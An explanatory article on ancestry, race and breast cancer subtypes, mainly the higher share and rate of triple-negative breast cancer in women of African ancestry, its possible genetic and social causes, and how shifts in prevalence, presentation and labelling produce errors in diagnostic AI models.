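# Ancestry-linked differences in how diseases present, and their effect on medical AI

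## What do ancestry, disease presentation and representation bias mean?

Ancestry-linked differences in disease are differences in how often a disease occurs, which form it takes and how it looks at diagnosis, between people whose ancestors lived in different parts of the world. For example, triple-negative breast cancer, a much-studied and aggressive form, makes up a larger share of breast cancers in women of West African ancestry than in women of European ancestry. These differences matter for medical AI because a model that looks for disease in scans, tissue slides or genomes is trained on data from past patients, and most patients in the large research collections have European ancestry. In people of other ancestries, a disease may be more common than in the training data, or look different.

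Genes are only one source of such differences. Childbearing, access to screening, other illnesses and delays before diagnosis also change the findings available to a doctor or a model, and they vary between groups for social reasons. It therefore helps to distinguish between ancestry and race from the start.

### Ancestry, race and ethnicity

Genetic ancestry means the populations a person's DNA descends from. Geneticists estimate it from the genome and express it as proportions, such as 80% West African and 20% North European. Race is a social category that patients usually report themselves by choosing from an official list. Ethnicity usually refers to shared culture, though the US census uses the word only for whether a person is Hispanic or Latino. These categories vary by country. Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025), in *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*,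 point out that Brazilians may identify with different races in different social settings, and that the Dutch use country of birth instead of race.

Two people's genomes differ at about one site in 1,000, according to the National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023). The frequencies of genetic variants change gradually with geographic distance. The changes are slightly larger across oceans and mountains, but they do not line up with racial groups. Gouveia and colleagues studied 230,016 unrelated participants in All of Us, a US programme that collects genomes and health records. They found that about 93% of the genetic variation lay within racial and ethnic groups rather than between them.

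Many people descend from several populations that once lived far apart, which geneticists call admixture. Parents pass on DNA in long blocks that break into shorter pieces over generations, so an admixed person's chromosomes are a patchwork of DNA from those populations. *Defining Genetic Ancestry* (Jimenez, Lindquist and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual ways of inferring ancestry from this patchwork. All of them rely on reference panels, collections of DNA from people of known origin. The standard panel, the 1000 Genomes Project, covers 26 populations.

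The widely used program ADMIXTURE treats each genome as a blend of a fixed number of ancestral populations, each with its own frequency for every variant. Suppose 80% of chromosomes in population A and 20% in population B carry a particular variant. If three quarters of a person's ancestry comes from A and the rest from B, each of that person's two copies has a 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65 chance of carrying the variant. One variant provides very little information about ancestry, so the program searches for the proportions that best fit a very large number of variants. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which genomes vary most and gives each person a position on them, without needing labels. Other methods estimate local ancestry, meaning the origin of each stretch of chromosome.

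In All of Us, participants who identified as Black or African American had on average 83% African and 14% European ancestry, but about 1% of them had at least half European ancestry. Their average African ancestry ranged from 77% in California to 86% in South Carolina. Hispanic or Latino participants averaged 50% European, 31% Native American and 13% African ancestry, though individuals varied very widely around each average.

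Researchers often turn these proportions back into groups, which loses information. *Association between ancestry and tumor somatic mutations*, an analysis of 40,425 women with breast cancer, grouped women by whichever ancestry made up more than half of their genome. Women with 51% and 99% African ancestry would therefore get the same label, and 2.6% of the women fitted no group. Navoly, in *Ancestral diversity in complex disease genetics*, calls the choice of reference groups and boundaries "somewhat arbitrary".

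### Why studies of AI mostly use self-reported race

Studies that use self-reported race instead of genetic ancestry do so mostly for practical reasons. Mammograms and pathology slides come from hospital archives, which record patients' answers to a registration question about race or ethnicity but usually hold no data on their inherited DNA. Cancer sequencing often doesn't help, because ancestry is best estimated from inherited (germline) DNA, and *AncestryGeni* reports that about 90% of clinical laboratories sequence only the tumour. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction*, which drew on 23,057 women at four hospitals in Atlanta, therefore compared them by self-reported race. Sometimes even self-reported data is missing. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* covered three British screening centres but could use ethnicity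 data only from the one that collected it routinely.

When patients are sorted into broad groups, self-report is a fairly good substitute for genetic ancestry. Thorn, Gadaleta and colleagues (2025), in *The clinical and molecular landscape of breast cancer*, compared the two and found 92% agreement in an American cancer collection and 93% in an English one. Those figures probably make self-report look more accurate than it is, since most of the patients were White and had little recent admixture. Only half of the English patients classed as genetically admixed described themselves as mixed.

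The larger loss from recording race as a single category is the variation within each group. Researchers need ancestry proportions to test whether a model's errors rise with African ancestry among women who all identify as Black. A single category also groups together people from very different parts of Africa. Gouveia and colleagues found that West-Central African and East African ancestry had opposite associations with body mass index, a difference that a label such as "Black" or "African" would hide.

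Race carries information that DNA lacks, such as how institutions treat a person. The National Academies' *Researchers need to rethink and justify*, a news release on the 2023 report, gives research on racism and health as a case where racial labels may be appropriate. Race is a sensible label for a hospital checking whether a model fails the patients it records as Black, but a poor one for deciding whether tumour biology explains the failure. Genetic data, at least, are improving. Our Future Health's *How access to new ancestry data will help to tackle disease* (2026) announced that researchers could apply for the genetic ancestry data of 755,000 participants in Britain.

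### Breast cancer subtypes, and the difference between a share and a rate

Pathologists sort breast cancers by testing the tumour for three proteins. Two are hormone receptors, one for oestrogen and one for progesterone, and the third, HER2, passes on growth signals. Cancers with hormone receptors usually respond to drugs that block or lower the hormones, and cancers that overproduce HER2 respond to drugs aimed at HER2. Triple-negative breast cancer (TNBC) lacks both hormone receptors and does not overproduce HER2, so neither kind of drug works well on it. A second scheme, PAM50, measures the activity of 50 genes and sorts tumours into luminal A, luminal B, HER2-enriched, basal-like and normal-like. Luminal tumours mostly have oestrogen receptors, and most TNBC is basal-like, but the groups in the two schemes do not match exactly. *Breast Cancer Incidence Rates in Ghanaian and US Black Women*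 (Davis Lynn, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) reports that protein staining and gene activity gave the same oestrogen-receptor result for 79% of 424 tumours.

Prevalence is the share of a group that has a disease at a given time, and incidence is the rate of new cases. Case mix is the proportions of subtypes, stages and severities among people who have the disease. A difference in case mix is easy to mistake for a difference in incidence. For example, in two hypothetical towns of 100,000 women each, doctors diagnose 200 breast cancers a year in the first and 100 in the second, and 40 in each town are triple-negative. A woman's risk of getting triple-negative cancer is the same in both towns, but the subtype makes up 20% of cases in the first and 40% in the second, because other breast cancers are rarer there.

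Davis Lynn and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern when they compared 1,071 Ghanaian patients with data from American cancer registries for 2013 to 2015. They adjusted the rates to a common age structure because Ghana's population is much younger.

| Women | Oestrogen-receptor-negative share of cases | Negative cases per 100,000 | Positive cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghanaian | 51% | 42.3 | 42.1 |
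| US Black | 29% | 43.1 | 105.4 |
| US White | 15% | 24.0 | 128.5 |

The rate of receptor-negative breast cancer is nearly the same in Ghanaian and Black American women. It makes up a larger share of cases in Ghana because the rate of receptor-positive cancer is lower there. Part of that lower rate may be due to undetected cancers, since Ghana has little mammography screening and screening finds receptor-positive tumours more readily. Between Black and White American women, the rate of receptor-negative cancer does differ. Rates are the relevant measure for judging whether ancestry raises a woman's risk. Shares matter for a model that classifies tumours, because they describe the mix of cases it will be given, whatever the cause of that mix.

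Presentation is how a disease appears at diagnosis: its form, its look on a scan or slide, its test values and its stage (how far it has spread). For example, Thorn and colleagues report that in England's 100,000 Genomes Project, women of African ancestry were on average about five years younger at diagnosis than women of European ancestry. Their odds of having a higher-grade tumour, one whose cells look more abnormal under the microscope, were 1.9 times as high.

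### From labelled cases to a score

To build most diagnostic models, developers collect images, label each one, and adjust a neural network's weights until its output, typically a number between 0 and 1, is close to the labels. They then test the model on new patients. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (Woo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used small patches cut from mammograms: 29,144 for training, 9,910 for choosing between versions of the model and 13,390 for the final test, with no patient in more than one set.

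How the data are labelled matters in any such study. Woo and colleagues counted a patch as positive if a radiologist had marked it as needing follow-up, and only 1.3% of the test patches showed proven cancer. Their model therefore learned to predict which patches radiologists would find suspicious, and a tumour that radiologists tend to overlook would have been labelled normal.

To turn a score into a decision, somebody picks a threshold above which the score counts as positive. The following invented results come from 1,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening.

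| Model's predicted probability | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Share who have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 490 | 2% |
| 10% | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| 50% | 60 | 140 | 30% |

If the clinic flags only the women in the bottom row, it catches 60 of the 100 cancers, a sensitivity of 60% (computer scientists call this recall). It correctly clears 760 of the 900 healthy women, a specificity of 84%. If it also flags the middle row, sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity drops to 54%, even though the model has not changed. Comparing two groups' sensitivities therefore means little without also comparing their specificities.

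The area under the curve (AUC) measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random woman with cancer scores higher than a random woman without it, with ties counting half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The woman with cancer scores higher in 60,300 pairs and ties in 21,400, so the AUC is (60,300 + 10,700) / 90,000, or 0.79. Random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

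Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed outcomes. This model is well calibrated in the first two rows but poorly calibrated in the third, where it predicts 50% and only 30% of the women have cancer. The AUC does not reveal this error, because changing the 50% to 30% would not change the ranking. Such errors occur along racial lines. *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* (Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues, 2026) reports that older formulas for heart-disease risk misestimate it by more than 20–30% in people of African ancestry in some settings.

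### Representation bias, and who is in the data

Representation bias is error that arises because the training data contain too few patients, or too few forms of the disease, from a population on which the model is used. Training reduces the average error over all cases, so it favours the common ones. If 95 of every 100 cancers in the data are of one type, an adjustment that helps with that type helps nineteen times as many cases as one that helps with the rest. Including more patients with the rarer types would reduce this problem but would not remove every bias. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, stress that some faults in a dataset, such as labels that are less accurate for one group, would affect even a model that fitted its data perfectly.

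An unbalanced dataset is a reason to expect errors, but only testing can show whether they occur. The main collections are very unbalanced. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American-led collection, supplies tumour genomes and slides to many AI projects. *Ancestry-specific predisposing germline variants in cancer* sorted 9,899 of its patients by genetic ancestry and found that 82.7% were European, 9.8% African, 6.6% East Asian, 0.5% South Asian and 0.4% Native or Latin American.

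TCGA includes 966 people of African ancestry across 33 cancer types, 180 of them with breast cancer. Their share does not look tiny for an American collection, but the count is small, and dividing them by subtype shrinks the groups further. *Precision oncology without borders* notes that such numbers are too low to detect mutations present in 5–10% of a minority group's tumours. South Asian patients are nearly absent. Thorn and colleagues found four among 1,064 breast cancer patients in TCGA, too few to check their English results against. The imbalance persists in newer resources. In a recent tumour atlas, *Are different populations fairly represented in single-cell omic atlases?* counted 78.3% European ancestry among the samples with a recorded ancestry, and 12.3% of all samples had none recorded.

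Genome-wide association studies (GWAS) compare many people's genomes to find variants linked to a disease, and researchers use the results to build genetic risk scores. Pomales-Matos and colleagues put the European share of participants at 90.5% in mid-2025. Corpas, Pius and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging genomics' greatest challenge*, had reported 94.5% for September 2024. The drop is not good evidence of progress, because the public tracker that Corpas and colleagues used counts a person again in every study that includes them. For 2021 it showed about 3.7 billion participants in the United Kingdom, a country of 67 million. The percentages therefore reflect how often researchers use each group's data more than how many different people have given DNA.

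Nobody can give a comparable figure for mammography, because the datasets seldom record patients' ethnicity. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* tabulated nine datasets and found ethnicity in few of them, while age and tumour type were common. The images' geographic origin gives a rough idea of who is represented. Most studies have used North American and European images, according to *Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection*, but *Development and evaluation of a deep incremental learning system* used two Asian datasets, with 1,775 Chinese and 5,000 Vietnamese patients.

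The main exception is EMBED, the Atlanta collection used in the study by Woo and colleagues, which holds images from 115,931 patients. In the study's sample, 42.5% of the image patches came from Black women and 40.6% from White women. But all the images came from four hospitals of one university, and the sample had only 1,147 patches of proven cancer across all races, ages and tumour types.

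## How much more common is triple-negative breast cancer in women of African ancestry, and why?

In the United States, triple-negative breast cancer (TNBC) is about twice as common in Black women as in White women. *Race, Ethnicity and Breast Cancer Risk*, a page by the American breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen, gives the latest registry figures. From 2019 to 2023, doctors diagnosed TNBC each year in about 26 of every 100,000 non-Hispanic Black women and about 13 of every 100,000 non-Hispanic White women. Even so, most American women with TNBC are White, because there are many more White women.

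TNBC's share of breast cancers differs by about the same factor. Black Health's *Breast Cancer Mortality in Black Women*, which uses the same registries, reports that TNBC makes up about one in five breast cancers in Black women, roughly twice the share in every other group. The two measures agree because overall breast cancer incidence is similar across the groups. The American Cancer Society's *Breast Cancer Facts and Figures 2024* (2024) reports that it is only 5% lower in Black women than in White women.

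American registries record race rather than ancestry, so they cannot show whether the risk depends on ancestry, or on which part of Africa a woman's ancestors came from. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing Black Americans with women in Africa.

### Tumours from Ghana, Ethiopia and Michigan

Most African Americans descend largely from West Africans, because the transatlantic slave trade drew heavily on West Africa. The East African slave trade took people mainly to the Middle East and Asia. If inherited West African variants raise the risk of TNBC, the rate of TNBC among African American patients should be closer to the rate among Ghanaians than among Ethiopians.

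*Androgen Receptor and ALDH1 Expression Among Internationally Diverse Patient Populations* (Jiagge, Jibril and colleagues, 2018) found this pattern in 605 patients. Pathologists in Michigan stained the tumours from all four groups, which reduced differences between laboratories.

| Patients | Number | Mean age | Triple-negative | Oestrogen-receptor-positive | Overproducing HER2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
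| Ghanaian | 286 | 49 | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| African American | 76 | 60 | 41% | 54% | 22% |
| White American | 153 | 57 | 23% | 68% | 21% |
| Ethiopian | 90 | 43 | 15% | 71% | 38% |

The Ethiopians were the youngest group and had the lowest share of TNBC, although TNBC is usually a larger share of breast cancers in young women. African Americans and Ghanaians had higher shares than the other two groups among both patients aged 50 or under and older patients.

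The percentages are unreliable as estimates for whole populations because Jiagge and colleagues used whatever tissue the hospitals had available (convenience sampling). Their American patients all came from one university hospital, and the TNBC shares there, 41% and 23%, were about double the national shares for both races. The African hospitals' patients may be just as atypical.

Tissue handling could also have affected the results. If a hospital is slow to preserve a tumour, the receptor proteins can break down, and a receptor-positive cancer then looks negative. The Ghanaian and Ethiopian hospitals could not afford the handling standards used in Michigan. Jiagge and colleagues argue that this cannot explain why the two African groups differed so much, since both hospitals had similar constraints. The argument is reasonable, but all the Ethiopian samples came from surgery, while the Ghanaian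 ones included needle biopsies. The African hospitals also had no consistent records of stage or childbearing, and nobody had tested the patients there for inherited mutations.

### How age and receptor-positive cancer change the share

A hospital series can show what share of breast cancers are triple-negative but not the rate, because it doesn't count the healthy women in the population its patients came from. The comparison of Ghana with American registries by Davis Lynn and colleagues does give rates, but for all oestrogen-receptor-negative cancers, which include some HER2-positive tumours as well as TNBC. As the previous section showed, Ghanaian and Black American women have almost equal rates of receptor-negative cancer, but it makes up a much larger share of breast cancers in Ghana because receptor-positive cancer is rarer there.

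That lower rate accounts for the whole difference in share. If Ghanaian women had the same rate of receptor-positive cancer as Black American women, 105.4 per 100,000, and their own rate of receptor-negative cancer stayed at 42.3, the receptor-negative share would fall from 51% to 42.3 / (42.3 + 105.4), or 29%, the same as among Black American women. Besides the lack of screening, childbearing patterns are a plausible cause of Ghana's low rate of receptor-positive cancer. Women there tend to have more children, have them earlier and breastfeed for longer, all of which are associated with a lower risk of that type.

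A young population can also raise the share. Among White American patients, receptor-negative tumours made up 32% of cancers at ages 25 to 29 but only 12% at 65 to 69. Half of the Ghanaian patients were under 50, compared with a fifth of the White Americans. Davis Lynn and colleagues discuss an earlier review of African studies, which concluded that youth and late detection could be the main reasons for the high share of receptor-negative cancer in Africa.

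The younger age of Ghanaian patients explains very little of their high receptor-negative share, which was between 42% and 57% at every age from 25 to 69. Shares calculated from age-standardised rates are 50% for Ghanaian, 29% for Black American and 16% for White American women, each within about a percentage point of the unadjusted share.

Age is a bigger problem in small hospital comparisons. In a London series, 22% of Black patients and 15% of White patients had TNBC (Siddharth and Sharma, 2018, *Racial Disparity and Triple-Negative Breast Cancer in African-American Women*). But the typical age was 46 for the Black patients and 67 for the White patients (Osei-Twum, Gedleh and colleagues, 2021, *Differences in Breast Cancer Presentation at Time of Diagnosis*). That 21-year gap alone could explain the difference in TNBC share.

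### West African and East African origins

The contrast between West and East Africa also appears among women living in the same country. In *Breast Cancer Characteristics and Outcomes in Canadian Black Women by Ancestry*, Wilkinson, Lofters and colleagues (2025) linked the census answers of about four million Canadian women to cancer records and grouped the 135,665 Black women by the ancestral origins they reported.

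| Reported origin | Breast cancers | Triple-negative share | Hormone-receptor-positive, HER2-negative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central or West African | 100 | 21.8% | 55.1% |
| Caribbean | 690 | 16.6% | 62.1% |
| Southern or East African | 95 | Too few to report | 68.9% |
| White | 56,300 | 9.9% | 75.7% |

The share of breast cancers that are triple-negative is more than twice as high in Central and West African women as in White women, but the Central and West African figure is based on at most 22 triple-negative tumours. Wilkinson and colleagues take the missing figure for Southern and East African women as a sign that their share was low. It probably was, but this group had so few cancers that even an average share might have produced too few triple-negative cases to publish.

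In Canada, Black women's breast cancers are more often triple-negative than White women's, and age does not explain the overall gap. Among patients aged 50 or over, 18.0% of Black women's cancers were triple-negative, compared with 9.4% of White women's. Among patients under 50, the shares were 15.6% and 13.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These figures are again shares of each group's breast cancers, and the rates look different. Multiplying the TNBC shares by each group's cancers per year of follow-up gives roughly 19 cases a year per 100,000 Central and West African women and 21 per 100,000 White women. The Central and West African women were much younger, with an average age of 37 compared with 50.5, so their rate would probably be higher at equal ages. Wilkinson and colleagues had too few cases to calculate age-adjusted rates by subtype.

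American data also show this contrast, and the differences are larger. Wilkinson and colleagues cite figures showing that TNBC made up 24% of breast cancers in Black women born in the United States, 24% in those born in West Africa and 21% in those born in the Caribbean, but only 12% in those born in East Africa. Poor tissue handling in African hospitals cannot explain this, because all these women were diagnosed in the United States. The share also varies within Africa, so "African ancestry" is too broad a label for this risk. Siddharth and Sharma report 46% at a hospital in Mali, in West Africa, and 20% among 1,216 patients in Soweto, South Africa.

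Ethiopians are an imperfect proxy for East Africans, however, because many have substantial ancestry from outside the continent. Martini, Delpe and colleagues (2022), in *African Ancestry–Associated Gene Expression Profiles in Triple-Negative Breast Cancer*, estimated ancestry for an international group of patients with TNBC. The median share of African ancestry was 97% in Ghanaians, 83% in African Americans and 43% in Ethiopians. The Ethiopians' estimated share of European ancestry was about as large as their African share. The reference panel contained only one East African population, the Luhya of Kenya, so the exact split is doubtful. Still, a low share of TNBC among Ethiopian breast cancers could reflect less African ancestry overall as well as a different kind of African ancestry.

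None of these comparisons includes a TNBC rate for women living in East Africa. A low TNBC share there could result from a high rate of receptor-positive cancer. That is unlikely for emigrants, because Southern and East African women in the Canadian data had a lower overall rate of breast cancer than White women.

### The search for responsible genes

The best-known inherited cause of TNBC is a damaging mutation in BRCA1, a gene that helps cells repair DNA. Such mutations raise a woman's risk by similar amounts in different populations, so they could explain the gap only if more Black women carried them. The evidence that they do is weak. Siddharth and Sharma describe a Chicago study of 155 high-risk families in which harmful BRCA1 mutations were less common in African American women than in non-Hispanic, non-Jewish White women. Wilkinson and colleagues note reports of raised BRCA mutation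 rates among patients in Ghana and the Bahamas, so the gene may matter more in some places.

Researchers have therefore turned to common variants, above all the Duffy-null allele. This one-letter change in DNA stops red blood cells from making a surface protein called ACKR1 (or DARC). The malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* uses that protein to enter the cells, so the allele protects against this form of malaria and has spread through sub-Saharan Africa. *Investigation of triple-negative breast cancer risk alleles in an International African-enriched cohort* (Martini, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found the allele in 97% of copies of the ACKR1 gene in Ghanaian women, 80% in African Americans, 53% in Ethiopians and less than 1% in White Americans. Those frequencies roughly follow the TNBC shares, except that the allele is far more common in Ethiopians than in White Americans, while their TNBC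 share is no higher.

An allele this closely tied to ancestry will be associated with anything else that differs between Black and White women, including income and childbearing. Martini and colleagues therefore also analyzed African American patients alone, adjusting for age and each woman's proportion of West African ancestry. Among 95 patients, each copy of the allele multiplied the odds that a cancer was triple-negative by 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 8.2). If 20% of patients without the allele had triple-negative cancer, the share among patients with one copy would be 46%.

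This odds ratio compares women with TNBC to women with other breast cancers, so it does not measure a healthy woman's risk of getting TNBC. An allele that protected against receptor-positive cancer would produce the same result. When Martini and colleagues compared patients with healthy women, the allele had no clear association with breast cancer overall after adjustment. The estimate is also very imprecise, and a panel of only 100 genetic markers measures ancestry too roughly to remove all of ancestry's other effects.

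*Admixture Mapping of African–American Women in the AMBER Consortium Identifies New Loci* (Ruiz-Narváez, Sucheston-Campbell and colleagues, 2016), a larger study, gives a stronger reason for doubt. It used admixture mapping, which searches for stretches of the genome where patients have unusually much or little African ancestry. If a variant that is common in Africa and rare in Europe causes a disease, patients will have inherited the stretch containing it from African ancestors more often than the rest of their genome. Social conditions may be linked to a woman's overall ancestry, but they have no obvious way to affect one stretch of one chromosome, so the method separates genetic from environmental causes fairly well.

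Ruiz-Narváez and colleagues studied 3,629 breast cancer patients, 601 of them with TNBC, and 4,658 healthy women. Four regions of the genome passed both their threshold and a confirmatory test, three for receptor-positive cancer and one for breast cancer overall. No region passed both for TNBC, and none of the four was on chromosome 1, where the Duffy gene is.

Admixture mapping should have easily detected a large effect of the Duffy-null allele, because the allele is an almost perfect marker of African ancestry at its position. African ancestry averaged about 81% in these women. If each copy tripled the risk of TNBC, African ancestry at that position should have been about 93% in the triple-negative cases, a difference that would almost certainly show up in 601 patients. If the allele instead protected strongly against other breast cancers, African ancestry there should have been unusually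 low in the 1,968 receptor-positive cases. The allele's true effect, if any, is therefore probably much smaller than the odds ratio of 3.4 suggests. Admixture mapping could still have missed a modest effect, or many variants with tiny effects that together matter.

Martini and colleagues also tested a variant in ANKLE1, a DNA repair gene. Among African American patients, each copy of one version multiplied the odds of having TNBC rather than another breast cancer by 0.42 (interval 0.23 to 0.77). This protective version is about equally common in African Americans (48%), Ghanaians (49%) and White Americans (51%), so even if the effect is real, it cannot by itself explain a twofold difference between groups. The variant would have to act differently in Black women, perhaps in combination with other genes or exposures, and no study here has shown that it does.

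Inheritance may still play a role, even though a gene has been difficult to find. Martini and colleagues had earlier found that breast cancer patients with more West African ancestry were more likely to have TNBC. But overall ancestry is also linked to social conditions, so this association does not identify the cause. Genetic risk scores, which add up many small effects, also have problems when applied to populations other than the one they were developed in.

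### The proposed immune mechanism

Researchers are interested in the Duffy-null allele partly because it could plausibly affect cancer. ACKR1 binds chemokines, the signals that guide immune cells to damaged or infected tissue. Red blood cells with this protein can absorb chemokines from the blood and release them. When red blood cells lack ACKR1, the distribution of chemokines changes, which may alter the number and type of immune cells that enter a breast tumour. If those immune cells are worse at destroying abnormal cells, more aggressive cancers could survive and grow.

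In a 2022 study, Martini and colleagues measured gene activity in the tumours of women with TNBC who had more than 35% African ancestry. They found 613 genes whose activity rose or fell as African ancestry increased. The pattern suggested that immune cells entered the tumours of women with more African ancestry more readily but were less active once there.

Because every woman in that analysis already had TNBC, the results may help explain why tumours behave differently, but they cannot show why more Black women develop TNBC. The differences might also arise as the cancer grows. Only 17 of the 613 genes were associated with ancestry in normal breast tissue, though that comparison included just 20 women of African ancestry.

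An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests that most differences between Black and White women's tumours are not genetic. *Identification of Distinct Heterogenic Subtypes and Molecular Signatures Associated with African Ancestry* (Davis, Martini and colleagues, 2020) compared untreated TNBC from 31 Black and 29 White women. More than 1,000 genes differed in activity between the two groups, but only 81 also varied with measured ancestry. Davis and colleagues concluded that less than 8% of the differences were due to ancestry and that the rest could come from other illnesses or the environment.

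The 8% counts only genes that passed a statistical test in both analyses. With 60 patients, many real associations would fail one test or the other, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the racial gap is genetic. Race and ancestry were also so closely linked in this sample that they were very hard to separate. The direction of the immune difference is unsettled too. Davis and colleagues saw a weak tendency towards fewer immune cells in Black women's tumours, while Wilkinson and colleagues describe research that found a stronger immune response but exhaustion of the T cells that kill tumour cells.

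### Childbearing, weight and deprivation

Childbearing is the best-supported non-genetic explanation, because having more children, and having them young, is linked to a lower risk of receptor-positive cancer but not of receptor-negative cancer. Some studies link more births to a higher risk of receptor-negative cancer, and breastfeeding to a lower risk. Davis Lynn and colleagues report both patterns in Ghana, though the higher risk with more births applied to cancers before age 50.

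Black American women have on average had more children than White women, had them earlier and breastfed less. Together, these differences should raise their rate of TNBC and lower their rate of receptor-positive cancer, which is the pattern observed. It is less clear that they are enough to double the TNBC rate. Susan G. Komen describes the increase in TNBC risk from less breastfeeding as small. For example, if not breastfeeding raised the risk by 30%, and 40% of mothers in one group and 20% in another did not breastfeed, the first group's rate would be only about 6% higher.

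Women in Ghana have more children than Black American women but also breastfeed more, yet the two groups have the same rate of receptor-negative cancer. Davis Lynn and colleagues conclude that these differences are unlikely to explain the similarity. The argument is suggestive but not decisive, because extra births could raise the Ghanaian rate while extra breastfeeding brought it back down.

Obesity has less support as an explanation. Black American women are more likely to be obese than White women, and abdominal fat is associated with a slightly higher risk of TNBC. But in one American study that Siddharth and Sharma review, TNBC made up 29% of breast cancers in obese Black women and 31% in those who were not obese. If obesity were the main cause, the share should have been clearly higher in obese women, unless obesity raised the rates of all subtypes equally.

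The evidence on poverty supports the same conclusion. In their 2021 study, Martini and colleagues cite research in which Black women had the highest rate of TNBC at every level of poverty. Davis Lynn and colleagues cite studies that found socioeconomic status was associated with receptor-positive cancer but not with receptor-negative cancer. Deprivation can therefore change the share of breast cancers that are triple-negative without changing the rate of TNBC. It also affects how soon a woman is diagnosed and treated, which matters for stage and survival. But income is an incomplete measure of social disadvantage. Osei-Twum and colleagues' review treats race as a proxy for racism, which women can experience at any income.

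Differences between states in TNBC rates among Black women are one reason to think that the environment matters. Rates were highest in Delaware, Missouri, Louisiana and Mississippi, according to the American Cancer Society's *New Research Shows Substantial Racial and Ethnic, Geographic Disparities* (2023). In *State variation in racial and ethnic disparities in triple-negative breast cancer rates*, Sung, Wiese and colleagues found substantial differences between states within racial groups. They attributed an important role to risk factors that people could potentially change, but did not show which factors account for the differences. Average African ancestry among Black Americans is unlikely to explain large differences in rates, because it varies only modestly between states in the All of Us data.

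The dispute is hard to settle mainly because these studies measured the possible causes in different women. Martini and colleagues adjusted the Duffy-null result for ancestry but not for births, breastfeeding, weight or income. Ruiz-Narváez and colleagues adjusted for ancestry, age and region, but not for childbearing. Neither Davis Lynn and colleagues nor Wilkinson and colleagues had genetic data. A study that separated the causes would need ancestry proportions, childbearing histories and social conditions for the same Black women, with healthy women as the comparison group and enough TNBC cases to detect modest effects.

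## How do differences in prevalence and appearance turn into model errors?

Triple-negative tumours make up about a fifth of breast cancers in Black American women and about a tenth in White women. A model developed mostly on White women's cancers will therefore receive a different mix of tumours when a hospital uses it for Black women. The resulting errors depend on whether the groups differ in how common the subtype is, how it looks, or how doctors label it. Only a difference in prevalence has a simple mathematical correction.

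### Prevalence, presentation and labelling shift

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, explain these differences with causal diagrams, which draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. In their basic diagram, a disease causes visible signs in an image, and it also leads to a label, for example through a biopsy. The patient's group, such as race or age, affects other features of the image, such as skin colour. If no arrow connects the group to the disease, its signs or its label, those other features are useless for diagnosis. Adding an arrow makes them useful, and each possible arrow corresponds to one kind of shift:

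- Prevalence shift is an arrow from group to disease. The probability of having the disease, P(disease | group), differs between groups, but the disease looks the same.
- Presentation shift is an arrow from group to signs. P(signs | disease, group) differs, so the same disease looks different.
- Labelling shift is an arrow from group to label. P(label | disease, group) differs, so patients with the same disease get different diagnoses in the records.

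These arrows do not mean that race itself causes disease. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses similar diagrams in which an unmeasured cause varies between groups. For breast cancer, that cause could be an inherited variant, childbearing or delayed diagnosis.

The same biological difference can be a prevalence shift for one model and a presentation shift for another, depending on the model's task. A higher share of triple-negative cancers is a prevalence shift for a model that sorts known breast cancers into triple-negative and other types. It is a presentation shift for a model that detects any cancer on a mammogram, because the typical appearance of "cancer" changes even if each subtype looks the same.

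Several shifts can occur together. For example, the slow tissue preservation discussed earlier causes a labelling shift, and the same hospital's patients may also truly have more TNBC. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) adds acquisition shift, in which the scanner or imaging protocol changes but the patients' anatomy does not.

### Which differences should a model use?

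A model can often predict better by using information about a patient's group. Whether it should do so depends on where the difference comes from. Jones and colleagues give a pair of examples for each shift:

| Shift | Difference a model should use | Difference a model should not use |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics affects which patients of each race enter the data |
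| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound later in the disease than others |
| Labelling | Doctors consider age when they distinguish osteoporosis from similar diseases | Software that labels X-rays from written reports makes more mistakes in some languages |

Their rough test is to imagine doctors using the model in an unbiased setting and ask whether the difference would still exist. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease would remain, but a link created by unequal access to skin clinics would disappear.

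This test is harder to apply to injustices that persist. If women in a poor region reach hospital late, the cause is unfair, but their tumours are more advanced, and a model that ignored this would probably diagnose them less accurately. Jones and colleagues also suggest asking whether a known biological mechanism explains the difference and whether a medical ethicist would accept a model using it. The answers can conflict, so the framework makes the choice explicit but doesn't settle it.

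Data alone cannot distinguish the two columns of the table. Suppose that in a training set, TNBC makes up 20% of Black women's breast cancers and 10% of White women's. Those may be the true shares, but the true share could also be 10% in both groups if every Black woman with TNBC reached the hospital and only 400 of every 900 with other breast cancers did. The hospital would then have 100 TNBC cases for every 400 others, which is again 20%. The images and labels could be identical in both situations. If the 20% is real, a model should give Black women a higher probability of TNBC than White women for the same image. If it comes from selection, doing so would overestimate Black women's risk.

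American cancer registries can settle the question because they cover whole populations. Their figures show that the racial difference is real and that some hospitals, such as the Michigan one in the previous section, are unusual.

Some developers try to avoid the problem by training a model to discard all information about a patient's group. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proves that this cannot improve accuracy when the new patients resemble the training patients. Discarding group information makes predictions worse if that information helps to predict the label, and has no benefit otherwise, because a well-trained model already ignores information that doesn't help.

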